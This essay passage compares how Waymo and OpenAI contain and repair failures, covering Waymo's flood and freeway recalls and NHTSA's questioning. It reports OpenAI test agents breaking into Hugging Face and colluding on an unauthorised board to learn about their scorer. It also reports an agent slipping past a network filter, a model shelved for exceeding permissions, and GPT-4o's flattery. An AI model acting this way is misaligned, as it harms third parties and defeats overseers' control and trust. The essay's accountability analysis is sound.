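Two other Waymo repairs began openly as containment. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and slowed down but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving where and when they were likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo called this an "interim remedy" and wrote that it was still developing the final one. The report therefore shows that the software that failed to stop the car was still in use.

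Waymo had more trouble with freeway construction zones. The table combines the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later news from The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

| Date in 2026 | Failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the cars' awareness of closures |
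| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricts freeway driving again while it looks for the root causes |
| June | | Waymo installs new software and resumes freeway driving |
| November | California bars Waymo from freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones | Waymo stops freeway driving across the US and issues another recall, with the remedy unfinished |

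The repair after Phoenix did not prevent the failures in California, where the cars entered by a different route. Waymo then kept the cars off freeways, as an aviation engineer might, "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed". It concluded that the cars had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zones, or both. The June software addressed both problems and also slowed a car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone.

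Five months later, Waymo had to take its cars off the freeways again. It attributes the latest recall to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. Waymo has not published enough to tell whether this is a new fault or the June diagnosis was incomplete. The sequence resembles the security patches that Project Zero criticised, each of which blocked the last route of attack but left another open. Unlike those patches, Waymo's response removed the cars from the danger each time, although this meant withdrawing a service its customers wanted.

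### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

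If METR is right, at least two things went wrong, and each would need its own repair. The test environment's isolation failed, a fault that engineers can diagnose and fix in the usual way. The agents were also willing to attack another company to learn about their scores. That tendency may come from RL, which rewards high scores and so could make knowledge of the scorer useful, although METR's finding about the agents' motive doesn't establish how they acquired the tendency. Alignment training may have left misbehaviour in agent tasks unchanged, as in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment.

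OpenAI started with containment. It moved to stop the agents, and for two weeks in August it paused the RL that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Pauses and tighter controls on what agents can reach limit the damage while developers look for a better repair. Better monitoring would shorten the time it takes to discover an attack, which was about a week in July. None of these measures changes what an agent tries to do once it finds a way out. To change that, OpenAI would have to alter the model, most likely by further training.

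The containment soon proved incomplete. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

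The September incident is good evidence of a gap in the barriers around the agents. It is much weaker evidence about the cause of the July attack, because the agent was doing a different task and got out by a different route. It also does not show that training failed to correct the tendency, since that would require knowing whether OpenAI had trained this model against it.

The same caution applies to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI had therefore not solved the general problem by then, but its tests caught this fault before release, unlike GPT-4o's flattery. Shelving the model contained the fault but does not show whether a later repair will remove it.

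### Who has to explain a failure

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo in December, NHTSA asked for the causal factors and failure mechanisms behind the school-bus incidents. It also asked Waymo to list every related design change since March 2020, give the reason for each, and say whether it had withdrawn the old version. If Waymo failed to answer promptly and fully, it could face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

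One request required Waymo to explain the decisions that led to each possible violation and, if video didn't make the behaviour clear, to supply extra views of what the software perceived and planned. This request suits a system with trained parts particularly well. A company can meet it for a driving system that keeps separate records of perception and planning. A language model's developer would find it much harder, for the same reasons that an update to the model's weights is hard to interpret.

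NHTSA's public recall form has a heading for the cause, but in practice a company can leave it blank. Waymo did so in its recalls over school buses, floods and construction zones. It explained the school-bus fault under a different heading, but its flood report doesn't explain why the car slowed down without stopping. Waymo may still have told the regulator the cause, but other people can't check a cause that isn't in the public form.

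The NTSB, which is conducting a separate inquiry, can't force Waymo to change anything, but companies usually adopt its recommendations. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, from January 2026, reported that the inquiry would probably take 12 to 14 months. The board has already published the remote assistant's wrong answer, which someone watching the car from the street could not have known about.

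OpenAI had more freedom over what to disclose about GPT-4o. It published its diagnosis within days, and no outside investigator had the training records needed to confirm it. After the Hugging Face attack, METR examined the agents' behaviour independently, which is closer to the NTSB's role, but METR is not a government body and has no power to demand documents.

These arrangements affect which repairs companies have reason to make. Waymo has to answer for failures that school bus cameras can record, whatever the cause, so a repair that works only in its own tests will eventually lead to more tickets. A chatbot's developer may face no comparable outside check. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was so obvious, but they would have more trouble noticing a model that was slightly too agreeable, and a model that misbehaves only when it isn't being tested could go unnoticed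 for much longer.

Temporary repairs are also easier to recognise in transport. Waymo described its flood restrictions as interim in a public recall report, and the FAA labels some airworthiness directives "Interim Action". OpenAI's edit to GPT-4o's system prompt was also a stopgap, which the company disclosed afterwards. But an AI company can leave such an instruction in place for years without listing it anywhere, and its own staff may eventually mistake it for a permanent repair.

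A public label doesn't guarantee that the final repair will follow or that it will work. Waymo presented its school-bus update as complete, and a year later NHTSA was asking whether it had been adequate. NHTSA could ask this because Waymo had made a dated claim about a specific remedy, which could be compared with later incidents. People can't check most chatbot changes this way, because a typical announcement doesn't list the faults the update was meant to correct.

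These few cases can't show how often AI repairs fail. They became public because users complained, a school district had cameras or another company reported a break-in. Most of the explanations come from the companies responsible. Developers also correct many faults before release or in routine updates, and when one of those repairs works, people outside the company may never learn that the fault existed.
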